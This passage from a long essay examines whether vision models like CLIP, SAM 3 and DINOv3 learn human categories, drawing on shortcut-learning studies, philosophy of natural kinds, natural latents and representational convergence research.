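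This model's gap is partly due to selection, since the team used the model's results to choose the animals and backgrounds. But other CLIP models also did worse on the hard groups. For one network design, increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs reduced the average gap only from 20.94 to 20.00 points. A more carefully filtered collection reduced it to 14.42. Larger networks also had smaller gaps, down to 10.61 points for the largest one trained on the 2 billion pairs.

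More recent work disputes how much of this is due to backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, divided each image into regions that CLIP represents in similar ways, hid one region at a time and measured how much the match with the predicted label fell. They attributed only 6.23% of the errors in CounterAnimal's easy groups and 7.26% in its hard groups to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps.

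However, this method could miss some of the background's influence. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear. The method may find that CLIP used the bear's body and attribute the error to the animal, even if CLIP would have labeled the same bear correctly on snow.

A more direct test keeps the object and changes the background. Agarwal and colleagues did this with image-editing software for 33 kinds of object, using 20 backgrounds for each photograph. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, but it hardly changed for some kinds of object and fell by more than 50 points for others. The software may also have altered the objects, but an older test that placed the same birds on different backgrounds found a large effect too. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land.

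Captions also introduce problems. *From What to How* (2025) identifies more than 220 cases in which CLIP relied on something unexpected, including words with two meanings, such as "crane", and text in the image. CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than simple classifiers trained on category labels, but it did considerably worse with ambiguous words and text in images.

All these tests used models that label whole images. SAM 3 also has to outline objects, but Carion and colleagues designed its presence estimate to draw on the whole image, because an object is often hard to identify without its context. This helps when a few blurred pixels on a road might be a car, but it gives a misleading background another way to affect the result.

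### What later training can undo

Anything a model learns in pretraining has to survive the training that follows. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, studied this with small photographs of ten kinds of object. They laid a texture over each photograph and varied how often the texture matched the object's category, which they call the precision of the cue. With ten categories, a precision of 0.10 means that the texture gives no information about the object's category.

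They tested the networks on images where the texture indicated the wrong category. They had trained some networks from the start with a precision of 0.10 and others with 0.75. They then trained both groups further on images where texture was a highly reliable cue.

| Early precision | Further training | Chose the object | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.75 | None | 8.8% | 74.7% |
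| 0.10 | One pass through the data | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.10 | 48 passes | 0% | 100% |

A network first trained on data where the texture was uninformative relied on it much less. But one pass through data with a reliable texture removed most of the benefit, and 48 passes removed all of it. The textures were artificial, and the networks were small and lacked SAM 3's broad pretraining, so a large model might not change as quickly.

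Another part of the same study did include broadly pretrained encoders, among them DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. Park and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their output. When the texture was uninformative in training, the classifiers chose the object in 56.9% of the conflicting images, averaged over all the encoders. When the texture matched the object in every training image, they chose the object in only 11.4% and the texture in 85.5%. The encoders were the same in both cases, so the information about the object was still available, but the training labels in the second case fitted the texture just as well.

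*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found something similar without artificial textures. Training a new final layer on ImageNet, on top of CLIP's fixed image encoder, significantly reduced the model's effective robustness.

A team that fine-tunes SAM 3 on its own indoor photographs could therefore bring back a rule that pretraining had made unlikely. One precaution is to keep varied data in the fine-tuning. When SAM 3's developers adapted it to food and drink, they got better results by mixing the new examples with an equal amount of general, high-quality data.

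### Captions as more human labels

A sceptic can object that pretraining only postpones the problem. Captions are labels too, and people have written a finite number of them. If D(x) in the formula for expected loss is the pretraining distribution, then any two rules that agree on all its images still have the same loss. For example, a rule that marks cats in images taken on Earth but dogs in images taken on Mars would fit every caption.

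This is logically correct, and no amount of data will change it. But the rival rules that remain are less of a problem. Broad pretraining removes simple rules such as "anything furry", which a preference for simplicity would favor. That preference counts against contrived rules such as the one about Mars, which no existing picture can exclude, so the two replies are stronger together.

A simple cue can survive both broad pretraining and training on human masks if it accompanies the category almost everywhere people take and caption photographs. People rarely photograph a worker who is completely covered by a tarpaulin, and a caption for such a picture might mention only the tarpaulin. A rule that marks people only when part of them is visible could therefore fit nearly all the captions and still miss a covered worker on a building site.

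A defender of the reply can point out that people also learn categories from finite examples. A child hears "cat" applied to a limited number of cats, in a limited number of places, and then uses the word correctly for new ones. If finite examples could never convey a category, nobody would have learned what "cat" means, including the annotators, whose understanding of the word was supposed to set the standard.

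This is a good answer to the claim that finite data can't be enough, but it doesn't show that a network will generalize from its data as a person would. People who share a language also have similar bodies, senses, and uses for the things they name, so they tend to extend a word to new cases in the same way. Whether networks extend it that way too is an empirical question, and research on whether differently trained networks come to represent images alike bears on it. CLIP's trouble with familiar animals on unfamiliar backgrounds is evidence that networks don't always generalize as people do.

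The comparison also leaves out correction. A child who calls a dog a cat will probably hear that it is a dog, and can ask about the next doubtful animal. A network trained on captions gets a fixed collection of descriptions that nobody wrote in response to its mistakes. SAM 3's hard negatives, which are produced in response to the model's mistakes, come closer to what a child gets.

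## The reply from natural structure in the world

People mostly agree on which new animals to call cats, and one explanation is that cats are alike whether or not anyone names them. A cat resembles other cats in hundreds of ways, from its teeth to its gait, and no living animal is halfway between a cat and a dog. According to this reply, things in the world fall into clusters, and a good learner finds the same clusters that people name because it learns from the same world. The masks then only have to indicate which cluster is meant, which excludes a category like "indoor cats and outdoor dogs" because its members don't form a cluster.

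In this reply, as in the reply from pretraining, masks can pick out a category the model already has. The appeal to natural structure adds a reason to expect the model's categories to match ours.

### Natural kinds and property clusters

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine tried to explain why people project "green" and not "grue". Goodman had pointed only to how people had used the words in the past. Quine added that we are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that evolution shaped it. For example, an animal that avoids berries of the same color as the ones that made it ill will probably live longer than one that sorts berries by something like grue.

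Quine thought this sense was sometimes wrong. A marsupial mouse looks much more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo because the two are more closely related. Burke, in *Qualities, Universals, Kinds, and the New Riddle of Induction*, gives a similar case. People mistook whales for fish because they considered too few features, which he compares to observing emeralds only before a certain date.

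The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Cats, for example, have whiskers, retractable claws and slit pupils because they inherit them from other cats. On this view, no single property is essential, so a hairless or three-legged cat is still a cat, and there can be borderline cases.

Boyd's account gives a good reason to prefer "all cats" to "indoor cats and outdoor dogs". Inheritance works the same way in indoor and outdoor cats, so we can expect outdoor cats to have the properties we found in indoor ones. No mechanism connects indoor cats with outdoor dogs. Norton's reply to Goodman relied on similar facts about gems.

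However, the mechanism that makes certain appearances go together is outside the image, so a network that receives only pixels can discover which ones go together but may not discover why. A network trained on photographs of mice, marsupial mice and kangaroos might group the mice with the marsupial mice. That grouping would satisfy people who want a category based on looks, but not a biologist, because marsupial mice are more closely related to kangaroos.

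### Natural properties and reference magnetism

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, independently of anyone's language or interests. The most natural ones are fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of the fundamental ones. "Green" is far from fundamental, but "grue" is farther, because it is defined in terms of green, blue and a date.

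Lewis used this ranking to explain how words get their meanings. Hilary Putnam had argued that if words only had to make our sentences true, they could refer to almost anything. Lewis replied that a word refers to the candidate that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract words. If "cat" and "catdog" (a cat indoors or a dog outdoors) fit every use of a word equally well, the word means "cat".

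Lewis's view also tells us which language to use when we count the bits in a rule, namely the one whose basic terms name the fundamental properties. But nobody can define "cat" in terms of mass and charge, so we can't compare the length of that definition with the length of one for "anything furry". The shortcut "anything furry" might turn out to be the more natural of the two.

This isn't a serious problem for the English word "cat", because English speakers don't call furry slippers cats, so their use of the word rules out the shortcut meaning "anything furry". A network trained only on indoor masks has a much smaller record of use. If "cat" and "anything furry" fit that record equally well, reference magnetism favors whichever is more natural.

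Like externalism, reference magnetism can explain what a word means without predicting what a network will do. To predict that a network won't mark the dog on the lawn, we need a reason to think that learners find natural categories.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which one learner can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Call two observed parts of a system X₁ and X₂, and the latent Λ. Then Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

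1. Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we know it, the motions of particles in one portion give almost no information about those in a distant portion.

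Suppose half the photographs in a set show cats and half show dogs. Cats have four equally common types of head and four equally common types of tail. Dogs have four other types of each. Within a species, every type of head is equally likely to occur with every type of tail.

Let X₁ be the head and X₂ the tail. Across all the photographs, a particular type of cat tail has a probability of 1/8. Seeing a cat's head raises the probability to 1/4, so the head gives information about the tail. But if we know that the animal is a cat, the probability is 1/4 whichever head it has. Species therefore meets the mediation condition. It also meets the redundancy condition, since either the head or the tail alone identifies the species.

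Suppose a second learner has no concept of species and sorts the animals into eight groups by type of head. Its latent also explains the connection between heads and tails. We can translate its groups into species by calling four of them cats and the other four dogs. The theorem shows that a similar translation is always possible when one learner's latent is natural, because that latent is a function of any latent another learner uses to explain the connection between the same parts.

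Conversely, if a learner can guarantee such a translation whatever latent the other learner uses, its own latent must be natural. The other learner might use the head or the tail as its latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. A concept that we can translate from both must be recoverable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners have natural latents, we can translate each latent into the other.

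The theorem also allows for errors. Suppose that mediation holds exactly but a head or tail alone makes us 95% sure of the species. The remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem limits the uncertainty left after translation to twice that, or 0.57 bits, which is a weak guarantee because there was only 1 bit to begin with. At 99%, the limit is 0.16 bits.

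The theorem's main assumptions are that both learners make the same predictions about the observed parts, that they divide the system into the same parts, and that each learner's latent fully explains how the parts are connected. Wentworth and Lorell also warn that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

Suppose we change the example so that half the animals of each species are black all over and half are white. A black head now predicts a black tail even if we know the species, so species alone no longer meets the mediation condition. The natural latent is the combination of species and color, which has four values. Any category we define from these values is also recoverable from the head or the tail, including both "cat" and "black cat or white dog". Both learners can express both categories, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a word or a set of masks picks out.

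The same can happen with "indoor cat or outdoor dog" if we choose different parts. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of a photograph, and each half shows part of the animal and part of the setting. The natural latent may then include the setting as well as the species.

If all the photographs show indoor scenes, the assumption that two learners make the same predictions applies only to those scenes. The learners could then satisfy the theorem and still mark different animals in outdoor scenes.

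Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners will often find natural latents, because a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part from another would benefit from keeping only the information the parts share. They offer this as an intuition, not as part of the theorem, and experiments with real networks provide some evidence for it.

### Objects found without masks

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bike, where any small patch of the bike is enough to tell its color. If patches of the same object generally share information like this, a network might learn to represent objects from images alone, without masks.

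Meta's DINO models are a good test case. The original 2021 DINO learned to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also learned to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. According to *Introducing DINOv3*, Meta scaled this training to 7 billion parameters and 1.7 billion images without human supervision. DINOv3 appears to be the latest version as of October 2026.

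In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models' features separate objects, using TokenCut. This method compares every pair of patches and divides them into two groups, so that patches are similar within each group and different between groups. It treats one group as the object. The score, CorLoc, is the percentage of images in which a box around that group has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box around a real object.

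| Model | Learned from | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (base size) | Images | 60.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 55.6 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 66.1 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images | 26.1 | 29.7 | 20.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 20.5 | 24.7 | 18.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 14.2 | 18.2 | 13.5 |

DINOv3 found an object in about two-thirds of the VOC 2007 images, which supports the idea that objects stand out in the data itself. But Web-DINO, which also learned without labels, did much worse, so training on images alone isn't enough. TokenCut's similarity threshold was also tuned for each model, so the test may not have been completely free of human labels.

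Perception Encoder had the lowest scores, although a version of it was the best starting point for SAM 3. So separating objects without labels seems to be a different ability from learning which objects a phrase applies to.

The result also depends on which features we compare. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, used smaller models and features from a different stage of the last layer. Their base-size DINOv3 scored only 42.5 on VOC 2007. When they gave the model an image of random noise, its features still formed smooth patterns across the image. In natural images, the same patterns accounted for most of the variation between patches and obscured the objects. Reducing their influence raised the score to 68.1, so the original features already contained the information about objects.

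In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), 72 students looked at photographs with two dots on them and decided whether both dots were on the same object. The test had 1,020 combinations of photograph and dots. The team then trained a small classifier to make the same decision from a model's features at the two dots. With DINOv3, the classifier was right 91.9% of the time, while the students averaged 90%. With a network of the same design trained on category labels, it was right 70.6% or 72.2% of the time, depending on the training data.

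Across nine models, those whose features separated objects more clearly also predicted the students' reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95. DINOv3 was the best at both. This suggests that its features reflect some of what makes objects easy or hard for people to tell apart.

However, the classifier learned from about 30,000 examples based on COCO's human annotations, and the team had removed photographs in which the intended object was ambiguous. The test therefore doesn't show what the features would do with a mirror and its frame.

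Both tests concern where one object ends and another begins. They provide evidence against rivals that ignore the edges of objects, but don't show which objects belong together in a category. A point-matching test comes closer to showing this. Given a point on one object, such as a cat's ear, the model must find the same point on another object of the same class. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3's features matched 58.7% of points correctly. The features therefore capture something that different cats have in common, even though the model was trained without labels identifying which images showed cats.

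### Whether different networks converge

If the world has a structure that good learners find, different networks should represent it in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

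To test the idea, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the 10 nearest neighbors according to a vision model, and for its caption, the 10 nearest neighbors according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common:

score = average over all pairs of |N_image ∩ N_text| / k

Here k is the number of neighbors. If three of the 10 match, the score for that pair is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

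Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more images. With DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score on the original 1,024 pairs was 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. This means the two models' lists of 10 neighbors had between one and two in common on average. When the neighbors could come from 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008.

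A larger collection makes the test harder because it contains closer matches. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large one, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. The test was still possible on the larger collections, where pairs of vision models or pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text also remained stable when the number of neighbors was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

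Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among the newest ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with DINOv2.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) raises a different problem, that similarity scores can rise simply because the models are larger. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the scores with scores for randomly shuffled data. The trend toward greater overall similarity largely disappeared, but models still increasingly agreed on which items were neighbors. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighborhoods were about 1% of the data, so the remaining agreement was also about broad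 categories.

Broad agreement between image and text models suggests that a segmentation model will probably have separate categories for cats and cars, whatever it learned from. But rival rules for a category often differ over details, such as whether it includes wildcats or toys, and image and text models disagree on these details.

Agreement among vision models is stronger evidence, though networks that learn from similar images could share mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more general objection that convergence gives no criterion for what a representation is about. If ten networks all respond to cats and to small dogs seen at dusk, their agreement doesn't show that they represent cats and misclassify the dogs, rather than represent a category that includes both.

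### Useful patterns that people do not see

Networks also converge on features that people don't use. An adversarial example made to fool one network often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. These shared mistakes would be unexplained if each network had memorized its own random noise, as researchers first suspected.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered photographs slightly so that a network would mislabel them, then treated the wrong labels as correct. A photograph labeled "cat" might still look like a dog to people. New networks trained only on these images did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained information that really predicts the categories. Ilyas and colleagues called such features non-robust because small alterations can reverse them. When they removed these features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but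 less accurate on ordinary photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers what adversarial examples mean for Quine's answer to Goodman. Evolution may explain why people find some similarities obvious, but it doesn't show that other features are unsuitable for prediction, and networks seem to have found some that are suitable. Buckner asks whether these features are real properties that people can't perceive or artifacts of how networks process images.

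An artifact can be useful for prediction without being a property of the thing we want to know about. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where a light source is, but its shape depends on the lens, and nothing in the scene has that shape. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine as he cycled past. The zigzag pattern he saw was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

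Other features are real although most people can't see them. Many birds have an extra type of color receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may look strikingly colorful to them. We can't dismiss a feature as an artifact just because it is invisible to people.

Buckner suggests studying which design choices in a network produce which features, checking whether a feature also appears with very different methods, and testing whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world. He adds that what counts as an artifact depends partly on our purposes. For example, a film director may want lens flares in a scene.

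The patterns in DINOv3's response to random noise are clearly artifacts, because noise contains no such patterns. They also show a risk in relying on agreement between networks. Lin, Qin and colleagues examined 24 models from 11 families and found much stronger patterns in every model trained to predict hidden patches than in those trained only on whole images. Someone who compared several models of the first type might have concluded that the patterns were real. The team identified the cause by training pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had to predict hidden patches.

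Suppose a network trained on indoor photographs recognizes cats by a very fine pattern that people can't see. The pattern could come from the structure of cat fur or from how the camera processes indoor light, and either would predict "cat" equally well in those photographs. A fur pattern will probably still be there when the cat goes outside, while one caused by the camera's processing of indoor light will disappear. If the network relies on the fur pattern, it might even be right to reject a lifelike toy that fools every annotator.

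### Which categories have natural boundaries

The reply works best for living things. Cats and people belonged to clusters before anyone drew a mask, and the mechanisms behind those clusters keep working in places the training photographs don't show. This is a good reason to expect that a learner with varied data will find something close to "cat".

But natural clusters are nested. A domestic cat is also a member of the cat family, a mammal and an animal. If the training images contain dogs without masks, they rule out "mammal" and "animal". If they contain no wild cats, though, the masks fit both "domestic cat" and "member of the cat family", and only the second includes a lynx. Both are natural categories that biologists use, so we have to ask the team whether it wanted lynxes masked.

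A natural kind may also be the wrong category for the task. Whales are mammals, but a team that counts animals caught in fishing nets might want one category for everything that swims. A network that had learned the biological grouping would then need to learn a different one.

The reply works better for "person", because a human being is still human in a dinosaur costume or under a tarpaulin. If the tarpaulin covers a worker completely, though, every pixel in that part of the image shows tarpaulin. The worker is biologically a person, but that doesn't determine whether the mask should include the tarpaulin. Including it would be sensible for a vehicle that must not hit anyone.

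Chairs also form a cluster, as do cups, because people design the objects in each category for similar uses. A learner can discover that seats and backs tend to occur together, but the boundary between a chair and a stool depends on how people classify furniture.

The category "rider" also has some natural structure. Riding a bicycle makes people faster than pedestrians and less able to step sideways. A model that predicts movement in traffic could learn this cluster without a label. But the cluster doesn't determine whether a rider is also a "person". Where datasets disagree about this, nothing in the world shows that one of them is wrong.

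The reply is weakest for "drivable area" if the term means the area where a vehicle is allowed to drive. Two lanes can have the same asphalt, width and markings even though one is open to cars and the other is reserved for buses at certain hours. A learner might discover that both are smooth, flat surfaces suitable for wheels, but it also needs the traffic rules to exclude the bus lane at the right times.
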